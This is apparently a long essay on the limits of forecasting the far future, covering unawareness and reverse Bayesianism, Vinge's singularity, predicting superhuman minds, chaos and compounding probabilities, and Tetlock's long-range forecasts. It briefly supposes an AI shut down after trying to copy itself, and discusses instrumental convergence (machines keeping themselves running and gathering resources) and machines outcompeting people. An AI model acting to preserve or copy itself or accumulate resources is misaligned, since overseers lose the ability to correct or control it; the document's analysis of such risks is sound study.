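Steele and Stefánsson use "limited awareness", which other writers call "unawareness", for the state of someone who leaves a relevant possibility out of their reasoning altogether. Absent-mindedness can cause it, but over centuries the main cause is likely to be that people don't yet have the concept. Limited awareness differs from being unsure, since someone who is unsure whether it will rain knows what rain is.

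Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a reasonable alternative. Scientists had discovered the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but it played no part in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson think Iceland was arguably right to choose hydropower, although the people who chose it didn't know one of the best reasons for doing so. They assigned no probability, not even zero, to coal damaging the climate, so there was nothing to compare with the average of later beliefs.

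In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) worked out how beliefs might change when someone discovers a new possibility. They build the list of possibilities from actions and consequences. Suppose a government can allow a technology or ban it, and either choice can turn out well or badly. Each possibility specifies how both choices would turn out, so there are 2 × 2, or four. If someone discovers a third kind of result, there are 3 × 3, or nine.

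Karni and Vierø give real examples of such discoveries. Columbus could allow for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but he could not have listed the discovery of a new continent as a possible outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. They didn't know that mosquitoes carried yellow fever, or that the bowls gave the mosquitoes somewhere to breed. The doctors knew about ants, water, mosquitoes and fever, but hadn't thought they might be connected this way.

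In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities and the rest share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø run this backwards. When a new possibility appears, the old ones give up probability to it in proportion to what they have, so the ratios between them don't change. Here is an invented example, in which a forecaster who has considered only two outcomes for the year 2500 thinks of a third:

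| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People govern machines | 60% | 45% |
| Machines govern people | 40% | 30% |
| The new possibility | – | 25% |

The forecaster has to choose the 25% some other way, but the rule then fixes the other two figures by keeping them in the ratio 3 to 2. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities.

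Steele and Stefánsson object that a new idea often changes the relative plausibility of the old ones. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of Einstein's special theory of relativity, but they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. Suppose a physicist is 90% sure that it does. Then she hears of Einstein's theory, in which it doesn't, and gives the theory a 50% chance. If she would still be 90% sure were the theory false, the chance that the measured speed varies falls to 45%, and the chance that it doesn't rises from 10% to 55%. The odds go from 9 to 1 in favour of varying speed to 11 to 9 against.

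Defenders of reverse Bayesianism could reply that the physicist now understands "the speed of light" differently after reading Einstein, so the old claim and the new one only look alike. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc, and in the physicist's case they are surely right. It is more plausible over five centuries, because words like "govern" and "machine" may well have changed meaning by then. But if they have, reverse Bayesianism doesn't apply to the historian's beliefs either, since she is no longer considering our claims.

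Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. The relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same when the new one has no bearing on how they compare. But we can't tell in advance whether a concept that nobody has yet will have a bearing on whether people or machines govern in 2500.

### Leaving room for the unknown

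Someone who suspects their list is incomplete can add an entry for "something we have not thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. Adding it can preserve part of the averaging rule.

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this with a trip to the beach. A woman assigns a probability of 40% to sun, 40% to cloud and 20% to some weather she hasn't thought of, which turns out to be mist. She expects that once she has thought of it, she will give sun 60% and cloud 20%, or the reverse, and she considers the two equally likely. Her expected later belief in sun is then half of 60% plus half of 20%, or 40%, the same as now. So she satisfies the averaging rule but is certain to break Karni and Vierø's, because the ratio of sun to cloud will change from 1:1 to either 3:1 or 1:3.

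Similarly, we may expect people in 2500 to understand power and government in ways we can't imagine, and to be much more confident than we are about who is in charge. That expectation alone doesn't tell us whether to raise or lower our own probability that machines will govern. To apply the rule strictly, we would have to list the beliefs they might have and say how likely each is, which is already hard to do for a study next year.

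Steele and Stefánsson reject a catch-all that means "every other way the world might be", because nobody can conceive of that. They accept a more modest one, which covers the sort of thing a person suspects they have left out. People already reason this way when they choose between staying at home and going to a film festival, partly to discover kinds of film they didn't know existed.

It is harder to decide what to assume about a possibility no one can yet imagine. In Karni and Vierø's (2016) theory, people have beliefs about how likely they are to discover such a thing, and they also put a value on it. Steele and Stefánsson read the theory as making that value depend on how much a person generally likes surprises. They think people can do better by looking at the past, for example at how often the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have been harmful.

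The philosopher Kyle Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) offers some evidence that the catch-all should be large for basic scientific theories. As Votsis summarises the argument in a review, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the theories they accepted, and later scientists adopted some of those alternatives. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. In a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he suggests that human minds are not well suited to "exhausting the kinds of spaces of serious alternative theoretical possibilities". *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* notes that Stanford took his cases from biology, whereas most debates of this kind had been about physics.

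Some past theories have held up, and a historian looking for replaced ones will naturally find them. Magnus (2009) thinks Stanford's problem reveals something important about science and explains its failures, but he expects the best account of science to be sceptical only about some theories and in some respects. Selective scepticism also fits our beliefs about AI. A historian in 2500 will presumably still accept that Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. She is much more likely to have given up our ideas about what intelligence is, since even now nobody has a well-tested theory of it.

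Forum writers who discuss how to help people in the far future disagree about whether past surprises can be used to make a numerical estimate. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* argues that the possibilities we know of put very few constraints on how to model the ones we don't. The possibilities people have thought of are not a random sample, because they tend to resemble things people have seen before.

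*Unawareness as a computational constraint* holds that we miss some possibilities because we can't do all the reasoning, and that what remains is ordinary uncertainty, to which ordinary probabilities apply. This seems right for mathematics. The FrontierMath solutions followed from things mathematicians already knew and could be found with enough reasoning. But Columbus could not have discovered America by reasoning at his desk in Spain, and a historian in 2500 will know about five centuries of events that nobody could calculate from what we know now.

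The catch-all also tends to grow the further ahead we look. If each half-century has a 20% chance that something missing from today's list comes to matter more than everything on it, the chance of this happening at least once in five centuries is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The 20% is invented, but even a much lower figure would make a detailed list of outcomes for 2500 look very incomplete.

A broad enough claim covers every possibility without needing an "other" category. "People will govern themselves in 2500, or they won't" includes outcomes that nobody has thought of, but "they won't" could mean extinction, a benevolent machine government or something we have no word for.

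### When the later observer knows less

We have assumed so far that the later observer knows at least as much as we do, but people also lose knowledge. The Byzantines burned enemy ships with a weapon called Greek fire, and nobody today is sure how they made it. Similarly, we can only guess how seriously Samuel Butler meant his letter about machines taking over.

Suppose that engineers shut down an AI system in 2026 because it had tried to copy itself. They are certain of the reason, but the company later destroys its records, so the historian in 2500 gives that explanation only a 50% chance. Even if the engineers foresee this, they should still give it 100% rather than the 50% they expect her to give it. This does not violate the law of total probability, because they should give the explanation 100% on any supposition about her belief, including that she will give it 50%.

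In this case, if the historian finds a reliable note of what the engineers believed in 2026, she should defer to them. Similarly, Spohn thinks the original reflection principle is incomplete because it covers only learning and other changes for the better. He adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

Most later observers will have gained some knowledge and lost some. The historian may understand the workings of the AI systems of the 2020s far better than their builders did, yet not know why a particular company released one when it did. We can't expect her to be more certain than we are about everything, so we have to decide question by question whether to defer to her.

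She may also have dropped some of our concepts on purpose. Steele and Stefánsson leave shrinking awareness out of their model but mention that it can be a way of learning. Someone who stops believing in homeopathy no longer counts it among the possible treatments for an illness. Historians in 2500 might likewise have dropped "general intelligence". If so, they will have no answer to whether machines reached it by 2040, even with complete records of what the machines did.

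## Predicting the behaviour of minds more capable than our own

New discoveries would make the year 2500 hard to foresee even if people remained the best thinkers on earth. AI makes it harder still, because machines that reason better than any present forecaster may make many of the decisions before then. Some writers have concluded that nobody can know anything about a world run by such machines. Others think we can still predict a good deal about it, though not in detail.

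### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, first met the problem when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that he couldn't write this story and "Neither can anyone else." His account appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI.

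Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, turned this into a claim about history. He wrote that science-fiction writers had once set their stories millions of years ahead, but that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that it was close. He placed the wall at the moment when technology produces minds greater than human, which he called the Singularity and expected between 2005 and 2030.

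Vinge built on a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, who had guessed in 1959 when a useful artificial brain would arrive. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that Vinge quoted from it has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
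2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called this machine the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

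The third step also assumes that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If each generation of machines is 10% better than the one before, their ability grows without limit. If each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), no generation is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

Even if Good was right, his argument shows only that machines might become far more capable than people. Vinge thought that nobody could foresee what they would do because their minds might differ from ours in kind. A human mind running a million times faster, which he called weakly superhuman, would mostly do familiar things sooner. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach a human insight even after a thousand years of dog life, and people might compare just as badly with the new minds. Those minds might also copy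 and merge pieces of themselves, so Vinge thought that ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds that stay the same, might not apply to them.

In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vernor Vinge's singularity concept, and 13 sent comments (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Several rejected the claim that the future would be unknowable. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish can't think abstractly, and that a mind that can should be able to understand more advanced minds at least in general terms. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, although his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He then offered a milder claim, that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson found it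 hard to object much to that (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*).

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess shows that someone can understand a stronger mind in general without being able to predict its actions. Anyone who could predict every move that Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict its moves unaided, but they knew that it would try to win. The Arbital article uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of where they will lead as the program gets more capable.

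A forecast of the result doesn't have to be built up from forecasts of the moves. In the article's thought experiment, an observer who knows only the rules of chess watches Deep Blue play a club player. In a position with 20 legal moves, the observer gives each a 5% chance. A hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those odds. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If every position had 20 legal moves, the chance of guessing 40 of Deep Blue's moves in a row would be about 1 in 10^52, but Deep Blue would still be almost certain to win.

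The observer should also react differently to a surprising move that looks poor. If Deep Blue played it, the observer has probably missed something, whereas such a move from RandomBlue is probably just poor.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. With ten junctions and three choices at each, there are 59,049 possible sequences of turns. The visitor can't tell which one the friend will take, but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport.

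It doesn't seem strange that we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for weeks ahead without knowing when the heating will come on. The prediction works because the heating system keeps correcting the temperature towards a known target. If the night is too cold for the heater, the prediction fails, however well the thermostat works.

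### Three conditions, and three hundred years

Yudkowsky's visitor has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to do it and knows the city. In chess, the observer knows what counts as winning, that the game stays on the board, and which player is much stronger. The FrontierMath problems also meet these conditions. The goal is the right answer, the problem doesn't change, and Epoch AI's scores show roughly how capable each system is. All three conditions are much harder to meet for predictions about the world in 300 years.

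Deep Blue could not change the goal its programmers gave it. By 2326, machines may have redesigned themselves or built successors many times. A machine that designs a more capable successor is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers, since it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares studied how a machine could reason reliably about later versions far more intelligent than itself. Each redesign would have to be very likely to preserve the original goal for that goal to last. If the chance is 99% each time, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns. If it is 99.9%, the goal has about a 90% chance. Machines might find a way to make their goals permanent, but people would still need to know what those goals were.

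A goal can also be too vague to predict anything from. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives the example of a system told to "make the world better". Someone could know for certain that the machines of 2326 will still have that goal, yet have little idea what they will have done.

Deep Blue could win only by making legal chess moves, but a machine acting in the world has no such fixed list of moves, and it may know facts that we don't. Yampolskiy uses Arbital's term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that can win using options people would not recognise as winning even if they saw them beforehand. People of the tenth century had much the same brains as people of the twentieth, but a tenth-century general could not have planned for aircraft or radio. If told that he would face an army from a thousand years later, he could have predicted his defeat but not how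 it would happen.

**The gap in skill.** Chess players have ratings, which convert directly into forecasts:

| Rating advantage | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|
| 60 | 59% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

*Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. That is 58% of the points, so even this victory would have been a weak basis for predicting a single game. Nobody has a rating scale like the one in chess for running an economy or governing a planet.

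To predict that an agent will win, we also need it to be more capable than its opponents, not just more capable than us. Someone watching two copies of Deep Blue play each other can predict neither the moves nor the winner, and by 2326 the strongest machines may be competing mainly with each other.

The chess argument is therefore strongest for a conflict between people and a single, far more capable machine, where it gives good reason to expect the machine to win. It is much less useful for predicting a world that many machines have shaped for centuries, whether or not such a conflict came first.

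### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the difficulty of predicting the moves as an impossibility proof. It works by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show:

1. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person can then make the same decisions.
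4. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The third step is doubtful if the person can use a computer. Deep Blue's programmers could have run a second copy of the program and announced its next move in advance, without becoming any better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that the programmers give up the ability to predict the program's exact moves "without machine aid". This exception won't help anyone forecast the next 300 years, because nobody has a superintelligent program to copy, and the copy would need the same information as the original, including news of events that haven't happened yet.

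The fourth step works only if the person predicts every decision that matters. Someone who correctly predicts 99 of every 100 decisions may still be a much weaker player, because the hundredth could be the move that wins the game. The proof therefore shows that a person must miss some decisions, but not how many. Some are easy to predict, for example when Deep Blue has only one legal move.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He claims that nobody can predict such a system's actions "precisely and consistently", but says that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. He suggests, as a rough rule, that the predictor's surprise should grow in proportion to the difference in intelligence. This rule fails in simple settings such as noughts and crosses, where an adult who knows the game well can always force a draw and a superintelligence would play no better. Yampolskiy also quotes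 Arbital's point that even a machine less capable than a person overall might surprise people by searching among options they handle badly.

He concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be 100% safe. That doesn't follow from the proof alone. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which move it would choose, but if the program could produce only legal moves, they could be sure it would never move a rook diagonally. Knowing the limits of what a machine can do is sometimes enough to make it safe. His conclusion is more plausible for machines that act in the open world, where nobody can list all the possible actions.

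### What the laws of physics exclude

In the 1998 debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen called it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He suggested starting with what the laws of physics forbid. In 1982, for example, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which suggests that people could find further limits in known physics. Vinge, who had once suggested that any goal people could state and measure might be attainable after the Singularity, granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not.

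Some of these exclusions are very secure. Yampolskiy quotes the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because chemists know the rules of their subject precisely. Other exclusions may rest on physics that later discoveries will correct, and a tenth-century list of impossible things would have contained many mistakes. A bigger weakness is that physics rules out so few of the outcomes people care about. A world in which machines look after ten billion contented people and a world with no people are both physically possible.

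Physics also limits what more capable minds can predict. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, illustrates this with pinball. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of a disk. No machine could forecast the ball's path beyond that point.

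A machine might be able to control a pinball without predicting its path. A skilled player can keep the ball in play for a long time by using the flippers to react to each bounce. Someone who knows how good the player is can predict that the ball will stay up, although neither of them can predict where it will go. Superhuman machines might similarly achieve their goals in a chaotic world they can't foresee.

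### Expansion, competition and the builders' values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further than Nielsen. In comments on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His forecast requires only that one agent wants more resources, can travel through space and meets nobody able to stop it. But nobody has seen such an expansion from elsewhere in space. Perhaps there are no other advanced civilisations within view, or civilisations that can expand tend not to.

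The forecast is also of little use for predicting life on Earth. If machines set out in 2100 at half the speed of light, by 2326 they could be at most 113 light years away, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across. Even someone who predicted their speed correctly could know nothing about who would govern Earth.

Bostrom also thought that if many independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Agents that waste resources tend to lose them to agents that don't, whatever their goals. We could then expect machines in 2326 to move work to wherever it costs least and to trade when both sides gain, though we wouldn't know what they were trading. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competitors, and if Vinge was right that minds could merge, rivals might not stay separate for long.

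His most ambitious suggestion was to look at the people who build the first superintelligence. A superintelligence with advanced technology could make the world fit its values, and its builders would influence those values. So a forecaster might need only a short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each value would have a corresponding state of the world that contained as much of it as possible, and the world would probably settle into one of those states.

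A forecast based on the builders' values can fail in several ways. The builders might disagree among themselves, they might mistakenly give the machine values nobody intended, or the machine's values might change later. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure of naming the builders' values correctly, 60% sure that the machine will acquire them if so, and 60% sure that they will then last for 300 years. The chance that all three hold is about 22%. These numbers are invented, but the forecaster would have to be over 79% sure of each step to reach even odds. The forecaster would then have to work out what the values lead to. Bostrom admitted that this could be hard even for a value as simple as pleasure, since nobody knows which arrangement of matter would produce the most of it.

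### Subgoals that most agents would share

It may be possible to predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its values. An agent can usually do more towards its goal if it keeps running, has more energy and materials, and knows more. Philosophers call aims like these instrumental subgoals, because the agent pursues them as a means to something else. The tendency of agents with very different final goals to share these subgoals is called "instrumental convergence".

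The Arbital article illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine. Engineers who found such a machine might recognise superconducting cables and infer that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Someone forecasting the year 2326 could reason in reverse and predict that powerful machines will collect and distribute a lot of energy, whatever they use it for.

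Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that instrumental goals are universal and that, on further analysis, they all reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. Counterexamples are easy to find. A machine whose only goal is to switch itself off at midnight has no reason to survive until morning, and one that must finish a small task with as little electricity as possible has a reason not to gather more. Such goals may be a small minority of all possible goals, but engineers don't choose goals at random, so how many powerful machines will have open-ended goals depends on what people decide to build.

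A shared subgoal is also a better guide to general tendencies than to particular choices. Nearly every plan in chess goes better with more pieces, so strong players usually protect theirs. But they will sacrifice a queen when that wins the game, and weaker players often fail to foresee such moves. A machine might likewise give up resources to win another machine's trust, or take less because others would punish it for taking too much.

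Machines that seek resources may not seek the ones people use. Nielsen compared them and us to people and bacteria, which can both be said to dominate the earth because they mostly occupy different niches. Vinge found this plausible and imagined superintelligences preferring the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He added that less successful ones might still be stuck in our part of the universe. Both groups would share the subgoal of acquiring resources, but the consequences for people on earth could be very different.

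### Predicting the large scale

Some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out in detail what they will do is to run them step by step or do an equally long calculation. If a society of superhuman machines is such a system, forecasting it in detail would take at least as much computation as the society itself performs over the same period.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes that can't be predicted in detail without working through every step can still be forecast at a larger scale. They studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules about their neighbours. In findings that Yampolskiy quotes, they made these forecasts by replacing some of the automata with coarse-grained versions, which leave out the small-scale details but still reproduce the large-scale behaviour.

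Suppose, for example, that we start with an odd number and, at each step, multiply it by three and add an even number generated by a very complicated program. To find the number after a million steps, we would have to run the program. But we can tell without running it that the number will be odd, because three times an odd number is odd, and adding an even number keeps it odd.

Wells had earlier expressed the same hope with his heap of sand, whose shape anyone can describe without following a single grain. But a forecaster can't choose which features are predictable. In the example, the predictable feature is whether the number is odd, which doesn't help someone who needs to know how large the number is. Similarly, we might be able to predict how much energy a machine civilisation uses but not whether it leaves any for people. Israeli and Goldenfeld also knew the exact rules of the systems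 they simplified, whereas nobody knows the rules that a society of superhuman machines would follow.

Unlike a grain of sand in a heap, an agent can also study the large-scale pattern it is part of. If it understands the pattern, it may be able to change it, on purpose or as a side effect of something else. For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air stayed within a narrow range, and anyone who had measured it could reasonably have predicted that it would stay there for centuries more. Then people began burning large amounts of coal, which helped push carbon dioxide well above that range.

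## How forecasts lose accuracy as the distance grows

Most forecasts about human affairs become less accurate the further ahead they reach, though a few hold up surprisingly well. How long a forecast stays accurate depends on what could happen in the meantime to make it wrong.

### Errors that keep doubling

In a chaotic system, a tiny error about the starting conditions grows by a constant factor in each period. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, which takes about

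T = (1/λ) × ln(a/δ)

Here δ is the error in the starting measurements, a is the largest tolerable error, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, making the measurements ten times as precise only extends the forecast by a fixed amount of time, however precise they already were.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that a meteorologist starts with an error one hundredth as large as the most she can tolerate. Her forecast stays within that limit for about 13 days. Instruments ten times as precise would extend this to about 20 days, and instruments a million times as precise to about 53. To forecast the weather a year ahead, she would need a starting error about 10^55 times smaller than the one she can tolerate.

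The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but λ is far smaller. Astronomers estimate that errors in the predicted positions of the inner planets grow roughly tenfold every 10 million years. At that rate, an error of one kilometre in the Earth's position would take about 80 million years to grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun. In 300 years, chaos would enlarge it by less than 0.01%.

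Nobody has measured λ for politics or technology, and a single number might not describe either. The formula is still a useful warning, because if even a few aspects of history are chaotic, better data about the present will extend forecasts of them much less than people hope.

Past the limit, a forecaster can still use long-run averages. If it rains on 30% of April days in a city, she can give a 30% chance of rain for any day next April. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) states more generally that where little information about the present survives, the best possible forecast is hardly better than such an average, so extra work on the model gains very little. The decline towards that average can take many shapes, so a forecast that is poor at one distance isn't always worse further out.

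Forecasters can sometimes do better by predicting conditions that change more slowly than tomorrow's storms. Most AI weather models make a long forecast in hundreds of short steps, and errors build up with each one. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) trained a model on more than 10,000 years of simulated climate to make the whole forecast in one step. The model did about as well as the leading European system at forecasting weeks to months ahead, which is a real gain but still only reaches months.

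### Growth rates that fan out

Slight uncertainty about a growth rate is enough to ruin a long forecast, even without chaos. The table shows how many times larger an economy becomes at 1% and at 2% a year.

| Years ahead | At 1% | At 2% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 20 | 380 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 400 million | 19,000 |

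The difference between 1% and 2% annual growth matters little to a finance minister planning for the next decade, but by 2326 it would separate a world about 20 times as rich as today's from one about 380 times as rich.

The gap grows this wide only if a high or low growth rate persists, as with Weitzman's discount rates. If a coin toss set each year's growth at 1% or 2%, the economy after 300 years would very probably be within about a fifth of its median size.

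Long-range forecasts of AI are especially uncertain because forecasters don't know even whether progress will speed up or slow down. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AI can contribute to research, including research on AI, but each advance in a field tends to need more effort than the last. Which effect dominates in the long run depends on the difference between their growth rates, so a small error in estimating either rate can change the forecast from runaway progress to a plateau. The paper also raises the possibility that the present approach to AI will reach its limits by the end of this decade.

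In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tried to forecast how many AI systems will have traits, such as stable goals and a personality, that make them candidates for moral concern. He estimated hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, but his 95% range covers several powers of ten. He thought forecasters could probably rely on present trends until 2030. After that, what happens in 2035 depends a lot on what happens in 2030, and the same is true of 2040 and 2035.

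### Chains of steps

When each step of a forecast depends on the one before, the probabilities multiply. A story about the year 2326 with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true as told (0.8^10). Readers may find it more likely than that, because each step is likely on its own.

Small errors about the steps also multiply. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance, the whole story has a 35% chance, but if each has a 70% chance, the whole story has a chance of under 3%. Most forecasters can't tell 70% from 90% on most questions about the next century, so they can't say within a factor of ten how likely the story is.

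Two people can also give the same probability for opposite reasons. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who each gave North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. If the regime survived the first few years, their forecasts should end up far apart.

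This arithmetic is often used against long arguments about AI risk, and some of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration distrusted such arguments for roughly this reason. It is a good objection to a particular story, but an outcome can usually come about in more than one way. If five independent ten-step stories all end with people losing control of their future, and each has about an 11% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is about 43%. The sceptic therefore has to show that the other routes don't exist or are unlikely too.

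### A wrong turning in Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914 a group of conspirators tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, during his visit to Sarajevo. One threw a bomb that missed him and wounded people nearby. The archduke later decided to visit the wounded in hospital. His party changed the route, but nobody made sure the driver knew. The driver made the turn from the original plan and, when someone shouted at him, stopped a few steps from another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war.

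No forecaster in 1910 could have predicted that turning. Historians still argue about how much it mattered. It may have changed only the date and some details of a general war that the alliances and arms races would have caused anyway. But if the powers could have gone on avoiding war for another twenty years, it changed nearly everything that followed.

In 1919 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that the Treaty of Versailles did nothing to make the defeated countries into good neighbours, and that great risks to society had become unavoidable. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, calls this perhaps the classic example of an accurate long-term forecast. But in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to Poast and two other commentators, Tetlock and colleagues point out that what linked Keynes's general warning to the rise of the Nazi Party, or to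 the later appeasement of Hitler, was a series of events that nobody could have anticipated in 1919. Many critics of the treaty may even have come to support appeasement.

Accidents damage forecasts most when something amplifies them, as the alliances did in 1914. When something pushes a system back towards its old state, the effects of an accident may disappear within a few years. Forecasters don't know which kind of system they are dealing with on most questions about the next few centuries.

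### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

One way to measure how much accuracy forecasters lose is to check old predictions against what happened. Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried this with forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that it is hard to learn much from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but researchers who tried to verify it found figures only for other years.

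Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good record if they were 50% sure of each and a terrible one if they were 90% sure. Words such as "likely" don't solve the problem. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

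A long list of correct predictions may show no skill, because anyone can succeed by predicting easy things. A fair test compares forecasts with a baseline, such as the guesses of ordinary educated people at the time or a simple continuation of the trend, but old forecasting exercises seldom provide one. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the results.

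Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, and it shows how easily scoring can go wrong. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described which antennas would make up the stations for communicating with deep space in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because those antennas were already in place in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

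Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. In the 1980s and 1990s Tetlock had collected thousands of numerical forecasts from experts on politics and economics, on questions precise enough to settle. Muehlhauser looked at the scores and found that accuracy declined less with distance than he had expected, though it was low even at short range. On Tetlock's scale, experts' forecasts one or two years ahead accounted for about 16% of the variation in what happened, and their forecasts of mostly three to five years accounted for about 13%. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy in this project fell towards chance five years out, and people often repeat the remark as if accuracy had reached chance. At the time of Muehlhauser's review, Tetlock's 25-year forecasts had not yet come due.

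### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that ran to 2022. The forecasts came from two small exercises that had been a sideline in the original project. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. The rest were well-educated people who worked on other subjects.

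Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, confirmed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly. They avoided questions that were hopeless to forecast, such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years, and questions that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

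Of the countries on the list, India and Pakistan declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Because the exercises overlapped, some countries were counted more than once, and these three account for five of the 42 possible changes over 25 years, or 12%. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, or 23%.

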